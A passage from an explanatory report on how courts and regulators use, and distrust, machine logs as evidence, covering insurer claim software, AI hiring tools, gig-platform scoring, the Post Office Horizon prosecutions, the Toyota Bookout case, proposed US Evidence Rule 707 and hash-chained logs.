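Cigna's records also helped Cigna. One of its medical officers swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six patients. Those three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence, so the judge dismissed their claims about it before the main exchange of documents began. Zhao and colleagues showed that a company's own records cannot prove that something never happened, but the patients still had to offer some evidence that it had. A fourth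 patient, Randall Rentsch, had a 2016 letter that mentioned PxDx. It helped to defeat two of his three claims, because it could have alerted him years before he sued.

Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court's schedule put the trial in November 2027. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though that may matter less than what the doctors did before they signed.

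Regulators can get such evidence without a leak. Italy's data protection authority inspected the systems that Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, used to manage its riders. The software gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on ratings from customers and shops, and riders with high scores could book shifts first. In 2021 the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million after finding that the company had not properly told riders about the scoring, had not checked that the results were accurate and fair, and had given riders no way to contest them before a human. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that judgment in 2023.

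The authority investigated again after a rider died in a crash in 2022 and Foodinho sent a message deactivating his account. This time the authority examined the app and found that it sent riders' locations to other companies, even when the riders were not working. In 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million. In both cases the offences were failures to inform and protect all the riders, so evidence of how the system worked was enough, and the authority did not have to prove that a particular rider had lost a shift unfairly.

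In a Finnish credit case, the record of a single decision was enough to show discrimination. In 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused to let a man buy building materials on credit. Its scoring used his sex, age, first language and place of residence, and the company had not looked at his income. Finland's discrimination tribunal found in 2018 that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and threatened a €100,000 fine. The man didn't need statistics about other applicants because the protected traits were among the inputs.

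### Suing for the records

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had to go to court to find out what the companies' software had recorded about them. Uber had dismissed some of them for suspected fraud without explaining what they had allegedly done. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled for the drivers under the EU right of access. It ordered Ola to disclose information about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used to allocate work. Both companies had claimed trade secrecy, but the court found that this did not justify withholding so much from people whose livelihoods depended on the decisions.

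Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissals. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. That October a lower court found that Uber still had not given two of the drivers an adequate explanation, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. These findings concern access to information and the use of automated decisions, and do not establish that the drivers were innocent of fraud.

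In the United States, the families of elderly patients are using discovery to learn how UnitedHealth decided to end cover for nursing care. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses software, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient will need such care. The patients' plans stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes them. In 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed.

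UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of discovery to the named patients. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025, partly to avoid delay and duplication, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then settled much of what the company must hand over:

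| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, and on its design and use | The software's source code, rules and data |
| Names of the people who developed it | The medical guidelines behind it |
| Reviews of it by the company's AI Review Board | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Evaluations and pay incentives of staff who recommend care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
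| Records of government investigations into its use | Figures for the company's overall profits |

Without the code and data, the families cannot rerun nH Predict to check its estimate for a patient. They may not need to for this claim, because if the company promised that physicians would make the decisions and then used software to make them, it broke that promise even where the estimate was correct.

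The order also covers documents going back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the families can compare the company's practices before and after. The magistrate judge cited a Senate report that found refusals of such care more than doubled after the change. The increase could mean that software replaced human judgment, or that the company's physicians themselves applied a stricter policy.

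The families' theory of damages, if the court accepts it, would also spare them from having to prove that each refusal was wrong. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. In August 2026 the court had yet to decide whether the families could sue on behalf of all affected members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given them until mid-September to submit expert evidence on that question.

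### Do timings and overrides show whether human review was real?

Timings can show that a review was too short to be real, but not that a longer one was thorough. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but if the log shows that a claim was open for ten minutes, the doctor may have spent most of that time on something else. A company could also make reviewers wait 30 seconds before they can confirm a decision, which would lengthen the logged times without improving the decisions.

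Cigna's very short review time is an average, so it doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", but another doctor might have studied a few files carefully and signed off on the rest in bulk, which could produce the same average. To know how Cigna handled one patient's claim, a court would need the times at which the doctor opened that file and signed that refusal. A record showing that the doctor never opened the file would be better evidence than the average.

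Cigna could also argue that doctors did their thinking earlier, when they decided which tests suited which diagnoses. That could be a sensible way to process simple claims, and it is a much better defence if the insurance plan says that software will apply rules written by doctors than if it promises that a doctor will decide each case. The defence is weak against such a promise, and the timing proves a breach only when the plan contains one.

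Claimants sometimes have timing evidence without seeing the log. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, received one job rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. The timing strongly suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it does not show what caused the rejection, which could have been a score from Workday's software or a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a particular licence.

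The override rate, meaning how often reviewers change the software's result, is even harder to interpret. From 2014 Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. They may have been too busy or too deferential, or the software may usually have been right, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

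An independent check of the confirmed decisions can. Suppose software recommends 10,000 refusals and reviewers overturn 50 of them, all correctly. Someone independent then examines a random sample of 500 from the remaining 9,950:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that reviewers overturned | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals in the sample of 500 | 1 | 40 |
| Estimated wrong refusals that reviewers missed | 20 | 796 |
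| Estimated share of errors that reviewers caught | 71% | 6% |

Both banks have an override rate of 0.5%, but only Bank A's reviewers seem to be doing their job. The estimate for Bank A is rough, since it depends on one error in the sample, but the difference between the banks is far too large to be due to chance.

A random sample of refusals would give a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx refusals, according to a company document that ProPublica saw.

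Evidence about the reviewers' working conditions may be more useful than timings or overrides. The families allege that naviHealth told staff to keep patients' nursing stays within 1% of nH Predict's estimate. A reviewer under that instruction might spend an hour on a file and still have no real power to disagree, so the documents on pay and evaluations are among the most valuable that UnitedHealth must produce. The Amsterdam court's interest in the qualifications of Uber's reviewers also suggests that evidence about the reviewers themselves matters.

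### The data that discrimination claims need

Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday, which sells the software to employers, argues that it makes none of the hiring decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court accepted that Workday could still be liable as the employers' "agent". In March 2026 the judge let disparate impact claims go ahead, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it.

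Mobley's own log entries could not prove this. A hundred rejections may mean that the software disfavours older applicants, or that he applied for very competitive jobs. Besides other applicants' results and ages, he needs to know which employer and job each of them applied to. Without that detail, a comparison of age groups can suggest discrimination where there is none, as in this invented example:

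| | Under 40: applied | Under 40: advanced | 40 and over: applied | 40 and over: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Employer B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Each employer advances older and younger applicants at the same rate, but the combined figures suggest severe discrimination because most of the older applicants applied to the more selective employer. Combined figures can also hide discrimination at one employer.

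Workday uses a version of this argument against the group lawsuit. On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge not to let the plaintiffs represent nationwide classes, which it said would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It pointed out that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each employer chooses whether and how to use them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday also asked the judge to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. That group is limited to people whom the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened", and Workday said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the plaintiffs.

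Plaintiffs mostly cannot get the logs that could supply this evidence. In May 2026 magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over applicant data belonging to its customers, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's contract allowed it to produce a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler found that Workday did not control the data because it had no right to obtain it on demand. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together, but that may not be enough when neither Workday nor its customers want to produce the evidence.

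The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame. They received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any of them by mid-January. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Rita Lin questioned whether the lawyers were fit to represent such a large group.

Workday had tested its software for bias, but Beeler also let it keep the test data secret. Lawyer-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could mention the tests in a public fact sheet without losing the privilege. The ruling makes some sense, since a company that had to disclose every test might stop testing. But it also lets a company reassure customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret.

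Workday did have to hand over the reports on its own workforce that it files with the government, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff. The standard report counts employees by race, sex and type of job. It could show what Workday knew about disparities, but it could not prove the age claim because it leaves out age and rejected applicants. The judge will hear arguments on the class action in March 2027, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

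Even a complete set of logs may omit the trait at issue in a discrimination claim. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, except on mortgage applications, where they must ask. Many employers invite applicants to state these traits but store the answers separately from the hiring file. European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive traits. These rules make deliberate discrimination harder, but they also make unintended discrimination harder to detect.

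Investigators can sometimes estimate the missing trait. A graduation date indicates roughly how old someone is. US regulators have combined surnames with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods to estimate each borrower's race. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but can still reveal a large difference between groups. They do not work for most disabilities, which cannot be inferred from a name or address.

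With enough data, a regulator can also clear a company. In 2019 several couples complained that Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, gave husbands much higher limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. A single couple could not have settled the question, because their limits might differ for many lawful reasons.

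Some rules are plainly unfair even without statistics. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated through software that ranked riders partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts. The software treated riders who were on strike or ill the same as those who just stayed away. The unions that sued did not have to show how many riders had lost work, and Deliveroo weakened its case by failing to explain in detail how the ranking worked.

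### Winning without a log

An applicant uncovered apparent age discrimination at the tutoring company iTutorGroup by applying twice. In 2020 she applied with her real date of birth, and the company rejected her. She applied again with a more recent date but otherwise the same details, and it offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

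The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in a 2023 settlement to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants. The experiment worked because the alleged rule was a fixed age limit. If the software had only given older applicants a slightly lower score, two applications would probably have proved nothing. The experiment also could not identify the other victims, and only the company's application records could do that.

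The biggest cases against governments concerned rules or procedures that were unlawful for everyone. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. When data from a claimant and an employer differed, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time, the software found fraud, and the state could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times that amount. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

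The claimants sued because the state had taken their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to be heard. They did not need to know how MiDAS had reached each result to make that claim. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages for such a breach of the state constitution. The ruling only let the case continue, and the state then settled for $20 million, so no court decided at trial what it owed.

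Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated income wrongly. From 2015 the government checked people's fortnightly benefits by taking their annual income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. The calculation treated them as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and so produced a debt they did not owe.

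Even a perfect log of this calculation would not have proved that anyone owed a debt. In 2019 the government agreed to a Federal Court declaration that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was invalid because averaged income could not support it. It then abandoned the method, which it had used to unlawfully claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and settled a class action for A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. To challenge the debts, people had needed their own payslips, which the government often asked for years after they were issued.

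Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. Teachers complained that they had no way to check their scores. SAS kept the calculation secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because the scores depended on one another and it would have had to recalculate them all. Even a full log of one teacher's data would therefore not have been enough to verify that teacher's score.

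In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this violated their constitutional right to a fair procedure. He thought that if a public body's secret algorithm made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop using it for such decisions, rather than to make SAS reveal its secrets. The district settled that year and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they could not verify. A private employer could still do so, because the constitutional right binds only public bodies.

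## When should a court distrust a machine's own record?

A court has most reason to distrust a machine's record when the dispute is about whether the machine itself worked properly. In the Post Office cases, English courts trusted such records for years and convicted hundreds of people based on figures from a faulty accounting system. The US rules on authentication are much better at establishing that a log is genuine than that it is accurate.

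### What the Post Office's system recorded

In 1999 the Post Office, a company owned by the British state, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the branches. Horizon recorded every sale, withdrawal and delivery of cash, and used these entries to calculate how much money and stock a branch should hold. The subpostmaster regularly counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted some subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Horizon evidence reportedly led to more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

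A shortfall in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was the difference between the cash the system recorded and the cash counted in the branch. In October 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, used Horizon to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon ended up recording the delivery four times. Her branch now appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu traced 112 such duplicates to 88 branches over about five years. Nobody had tampered with these entries, so any check of the log's integrity would have passed them.

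More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court (2019) examined Horizon and found that its faults had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. Mr Justice Fraser held that the original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was only slightly better until 2017. The judgment dealt with general questions about the system and left each claimant's accounts for later. The parties settled for £57.75 million the same month, so no court worked through those accounts.

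### Remote access and the missing audit data

Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely. In the trial transcript, Opus 2 International's *Alan Bates & Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), counsel used "remote access" to mean "injecting, editing or deleting accounting data in branch accounts". The Post Office had publicly denied in 2015 that this was possible. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that his team had done it, and Fujitsu's own witnesses had to correct parts of their evidence. In the original system, support staff could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, which made it look like the subpostmaster's work, so a user name in the log did not prove who had made the entry.

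Notes of a 2010 meeting show that the two companies discussed how to correct a fault that had affected about 60 branches. One option was for Fujitsu to write a new figure into the branch accounts. According to the notes, this could lead to questions about tampering.

Fujitsu's audit archive, which stored the messages that made up each transaction, was the best record of what had happened at a counter. Subpostmasters had no direct access to it and could look up their own transactions for only 42 days, later 60. In a case like Dalmellington, the archive could have shown several deliveries of the same pouch of cash within a short time. The Post Office could then have compared those deliveries with its own record of what it had sent.

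A small dispute in Lepton, Yorkshire, shows why Fujitsu's fuller data mattered. The ordinary records indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment, which he denied. In fact, the Post Office's Horizon system had reversed it automatically after losing its connection. Helen Rose, a Post Office investigator who looked into the case in 2013, could see this in Fujitsu's logs, but doubted she would have recognised it if Fujitsu hadn't already explained the problem. She warned that her colleagues might misread the same data in prosecutions.

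The Post Office often did not request data from the archive. Its contract allowed about 720 requests a year, Fujitsu charged for more, and investigators usually relied on a less detailed management system. Seema Misra, a subpostmistress who was jailed in 2010, got audit data before her trial for only part of the period covered by the charge.

The archive was also fallible. In 2010, Fujitsu discovered that some of the extracts it had supplied contained duplicate records. Even a perfect extract would have reproduced any false entry the counter had sent. To recognise a false entry, a defendant also needed the Known Error Log, Fujitsu's list of known faults, which the Post Office resisted handing over in the *Bates* litigation.

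### What the Court of Appeal held

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew about the faults, so these defendants could not have had a fair trial. It also found that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice. The Post Office had brought these cases itself, as a private prosecutor, so the organisation that claimed the money also decided whether to pay for the data and what to tell the defence.

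The Post Office charged Josephine Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, with stealing about £36,000. Its investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money, and it insisted that she not blame Horizon. In the judges' view, the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a proven loss and left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

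The judgment also describes legal advice from 2013, in which a barrister warned the Post Office that someone had ordered minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults to be shredded. When records of faults may have been destroyed, a defendant's failure to find a fault is very weak evidence that the system was working properly.

The court dismissed three of the appeals because it concluded that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. A faulty log undermines a conviction only to the extent that the conviction rests on it. Parliament later took a broader approach with a 2024 Act that quashed the remaining convictions that met set criteria.

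### The English presumption

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common law rule, meaning one developed by judges. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on its output has to prove that it worked.

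Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 formerly made a statement produced by a computer inadmissible unless the prosecution showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction did not affect the statement. This was sometimes easy to show. In *R v Shephard* (1992), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to testify that the computer behind a shop's till rolls was working properly.

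In 1997 the Law Commission, the government's adviser on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that the section did not address the main source of error, people entering wrong data, and that it required assurances many parties could not give about other people's computers. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still rolling out Horizon. The old presumption about mechanical instruments then applied to computers too.

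The Law Commission expected defendants to be able to raise doubts about a computer that had malfunctioned. A motorist who disputes a breath test can realistically do this by describing what they drank, but a subpostmaster could say only that the money ought to have been there. The evidence needed to rebut the presumption was in Fujitsu's fault records and audit archive.

The presumption explains only part of what happened. The court decided *Hamilton* mainly on the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure, and many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Bringing back section 69 might not have helped. Fujitsu employees kept declaring in their witness statements that Horizon had been working properly, in almost the same words the section had required, although some of them had no way of knowing.

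In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Computer Weekly quotes the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, as criticising "a blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance" of digital evidence. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that software developers and the prosecution should have to prove a system reliable, because the subpostmasters had been unable to prove the reverse. The obvious objection is that many simple trials would become slow and expensive if prosecutors had to call a software engineer for every till receipt and phone record.

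In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a more workable rule. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known faults, its change records and any security audits. It would have to prove the system's reliability only if these gave some reason for doubt. In the Horizon cases, such a rule would have given the defence the fault list before trial, if the Post Office had obeyed it.

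According to EWI, the ministry wanted to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, leaving out what a device captures or records. That would spare the courts many pointless arguments about text messages and photographs. But the line is hard to draw for Horizon, which both recorded the deliveries and calculated the shortfall. At Dalmellington, it calculated correctly from false delivery records. A reform that excluded recorded data might therefore miss the fault that caused the shortfall.

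The call closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 its government web page was still marked "closed", a label that changes when ministers publish an outcome. The presumption therefore appears to be unchanged since the Post Office prosecutions.

### When the suspect software supplies the record

In *Bookout v. Toyota*, tried in Oklahoma in 2013, the software suspected of causing a crash may also have produced the evidence that seemed to clear it. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry in September 2007 when, by her account, the car sped up and she could not stop it. It hit an embankment, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said Bookout had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

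Data from crash recorders in other Toyotas seemed to support that kind of explanation. In August 2010 the US safety regulator NHTSA reported on 58 vehicles whose drivers had complained of sudden acceleration. In 35 of them the recorder showed no braking. NASA engineers then studied the electronic throttle for NHTSA and found no fault that could explain the complaints, but said they could not prove that none existed.

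The plaintiffs' software experts disagreed. Michael Barr, who had spent months studying Toyota's source code, told the jury that a corrupted bit of memory could stop the task on the engine computer that controlled the throttle. If it stopped at the wrong moment, the throttle could stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator. The task also ran many of the safety checks meant to catch such a failure, so the failure could leave no fault code. Philip Koopman, a specialist in safety-critical software, testified that Toyota's design fell well short of accepted practice.

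On this theory, the recorder data are much weaker evidence than they seem. The recorder received its accelerator and brake readings from the engine computer over the car's internal network. If the engine computer had partly failed, it might have kept sending old values. "Brake off" could mean the driver never touched the brake, or the computer had stopped updating the reading. The laboratory tests that compare recorders with other instruments can't distinguish these two cases, because they don't reproduce a failure of the engine software.

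| Evidence | Toyota's reading | The plaintiffs' reading |
|---|---|---|
| A recorder shows no braking | The driver pressed the wrong pedal | The engine computer may have sent a false value |
| No stored fault code | The electronics worked | The failed task could not report its own failure |
| NASA found no cause | The software is sound | NASA had not found the fault that Barr described |
| Tests in which engineers stopped the task | An artificial failure, never seen on the road | The failure is possible and the safeguards can miss it |

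Toyota replied, fairly, that Barr had shown how the car could have failed, not that it had failed on that road. If the absence of any trace counts as consistent with a software fault, the manufacturer could never use a log to clear itself.

Physical evidence that did not depend on Toyota's software helped with this. The car left a long skid mark, which the plaintiffs attributed to Bookout pulling the parking brake. The mark suggested that she was trying to stop, though it could not show where her foot was.

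The jury found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. The verdict did not identify which fault had caused the crash. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, so no appeal court examined the experts' reasoning.

A court should find out whether a log entry passed through the software in question before relying on that entry to clear the software of fault. If it did, the entry is at best weak support. For example, a brake signal wired directly to the recorder would be better evidence, as would a video of the brake lights.

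### Authentication in US courts

US federal courts have three main routes for authenticating a machine's output:

| Rule | What the party has to show | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that the process produces an accurate result | The judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably accept this |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that an electronic process generated the record | Whether the content is correct |
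| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original data, usually because their hashes match | Whether the original was correct |

Under both parts of Rule 902, the party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. A certificate would not have exposed Horizon's faults, because a copy of the Dalmellington entries would have matched the original exactly, including the false deliveries.

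*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a proposal by the law professor Edward Imwinkelried to abolish that rule. If the rule is kept, a judge may treat a modest showing of accuracy as a finding that the system is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, addresses this risk in a proposed note. It says that evidence meeting a proper reliability test would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but evidence satisfying the rule would not automatically meet that test.

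Forged logs are a separate concern, and generative AI makes convincing ones easier to produce. In a survey that the committee considered, only 15 of 931 federal judges had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The committee has drafted a rule for such claims but is holding it back. Under the draft, a party alleging a fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. That seems fair for a video of a public event, but a party challenging a log that one company controls may face the subpostmasters' difficulty of needing the company's own data to make the challenge.

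### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. US rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so a reading that a machine generates by itself usually isn't hearsay.

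In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, a 2015 appeal, the defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors used a Google Earth satellite image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had noted. The court held that a marker the program had placed from the coordinates was not hearsay, though one placed and labelled by hand would have been. It treated errors in the program as a matter for authentication.

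A single log entry can contain both machine output and information from a person. In the invented loan refusal, the software produced the score of 583, but a person supplied the monthly income of €2,450. A US court could often still admit the income figure under the exception for routine business records. In English criminal law, if a machine's statement depends on information from a person, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires the party relying on the statement to prove that the information was accurate. The same section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

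The hearsay rules don't distinguish between a machine that records an event and one that draws a conclusion from it, although the possible errors are quite different:

| Log entry | What the machine did | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Air India 171: fuel switches in "cutoff" | Recorded an electrical signal | A fault in the switch or wiring |
| Horizon: four deliveries of £8,000 | Recorded a transaction | A fault in how the software handled the key presses |
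| Horizon: branch £24,000 short | Calculated a total | Any false entry that went into it |
| Uber: object ahead is a vehicle | Classified sensor data | All of the above, and a poorly trained model |
| Loan: score of 583 | Predicted a risk | All of the above, and a model unsuited to this applicant |

As with the loan score, a court needs to test the model behind Uber's label only if a party offers the label as proof of what was on the road.

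A lay witness can sometimes present a machine's conclusion to a jury with very little testing. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin notes that no US rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's proposal would handle the officer's testimony well, but it is less clear how exceptions built around human memory and honesty would separate reliable risk models from unreliable ones.

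### Proposed Rule 707

The committee preferred to treat a machine's conclusion like an expert's. When a human expert testifies in federal court, Rule 702 requires the party calling them to show that the testimony is probably based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same test to machine output offered without an expert, such as a face-recognition match presented by an employee who only ran the software.

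Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main argument for the proposed rule, which is that AI output often serves the same purpose as an expert's opinion and so should have to be as reliable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

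The Justice Department replied that existing rules were enough and that the new one would "create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, supported the rule's aim but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that its wording would instead let in unreliable evidence more often. That could happen if parties took the rule as permission to do without an expert.

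The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness, whose testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for a January hearing, had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. That does not contradict the civil liberties groups, because face recognition and similar tools are not generative AI. A search of published opinions would also miss evidence that courts admitted without objection.

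On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and rewrote it for further study. The new draft covers only AI evidence instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output, but lets the court accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. It also requires the party offering the output to give notice.

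Under the draft note, logs would directly affect what a jury hears. The note tells judges to consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company that had deleted its inputs and old model versions would find it harder to get its AI's conclusions admitted. If nobody can explain a system, the court should usually find the method unproven, unless studies show a low error rate.

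Neither version would have helped much in the Horizon or Toyota cases. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, which the new draft's definition of AI probably excludes, and the Toyota recorders stored readings rather than opinions.

The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which oversees the drafters, made no decision of its own in June, and its September report lists Rule 707 only as a subject of continued consideration. The drafters scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to examine whether the AI rules are needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party facing an AI system's conclusion that no expert has backed has to rely on the authentication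 rules and the judge's general power to exclude misleading evidence.

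## How can a log be protected against alteration and deletion?

Cryptography can expose almost any later change to a log, but usually only if someone outside the owner's control already holds a hash of it. Write-once storage and forensic copies can preserve the entries themselves. None of these methods ensures that a machine records an event, or records it accurately. This has been a problem with lorry tachographs for twenty years, because drivers can cheat by making the sensor give false readings, without altering the signed record.

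### A chain of hashes

A hash chain follows the formula h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)), where e(i) is entry i, h(i) is its hash and H is the hash function. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this invented example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the applicant's score and keeps the last four digits. The chain starts from 0, and the second entry is the loan refusal, with its score of 583.

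Suppose the bank later changes that score to 543, so that the refusal looks less close:

| Entry | Score | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 641 | 0641 | 0641 |
| 2 | 583, changed to 543 | 4300 | 4260 |
| 3 | 702 | 9802 | 8322 |
| 4 | 618 | 3292 | 8532 |

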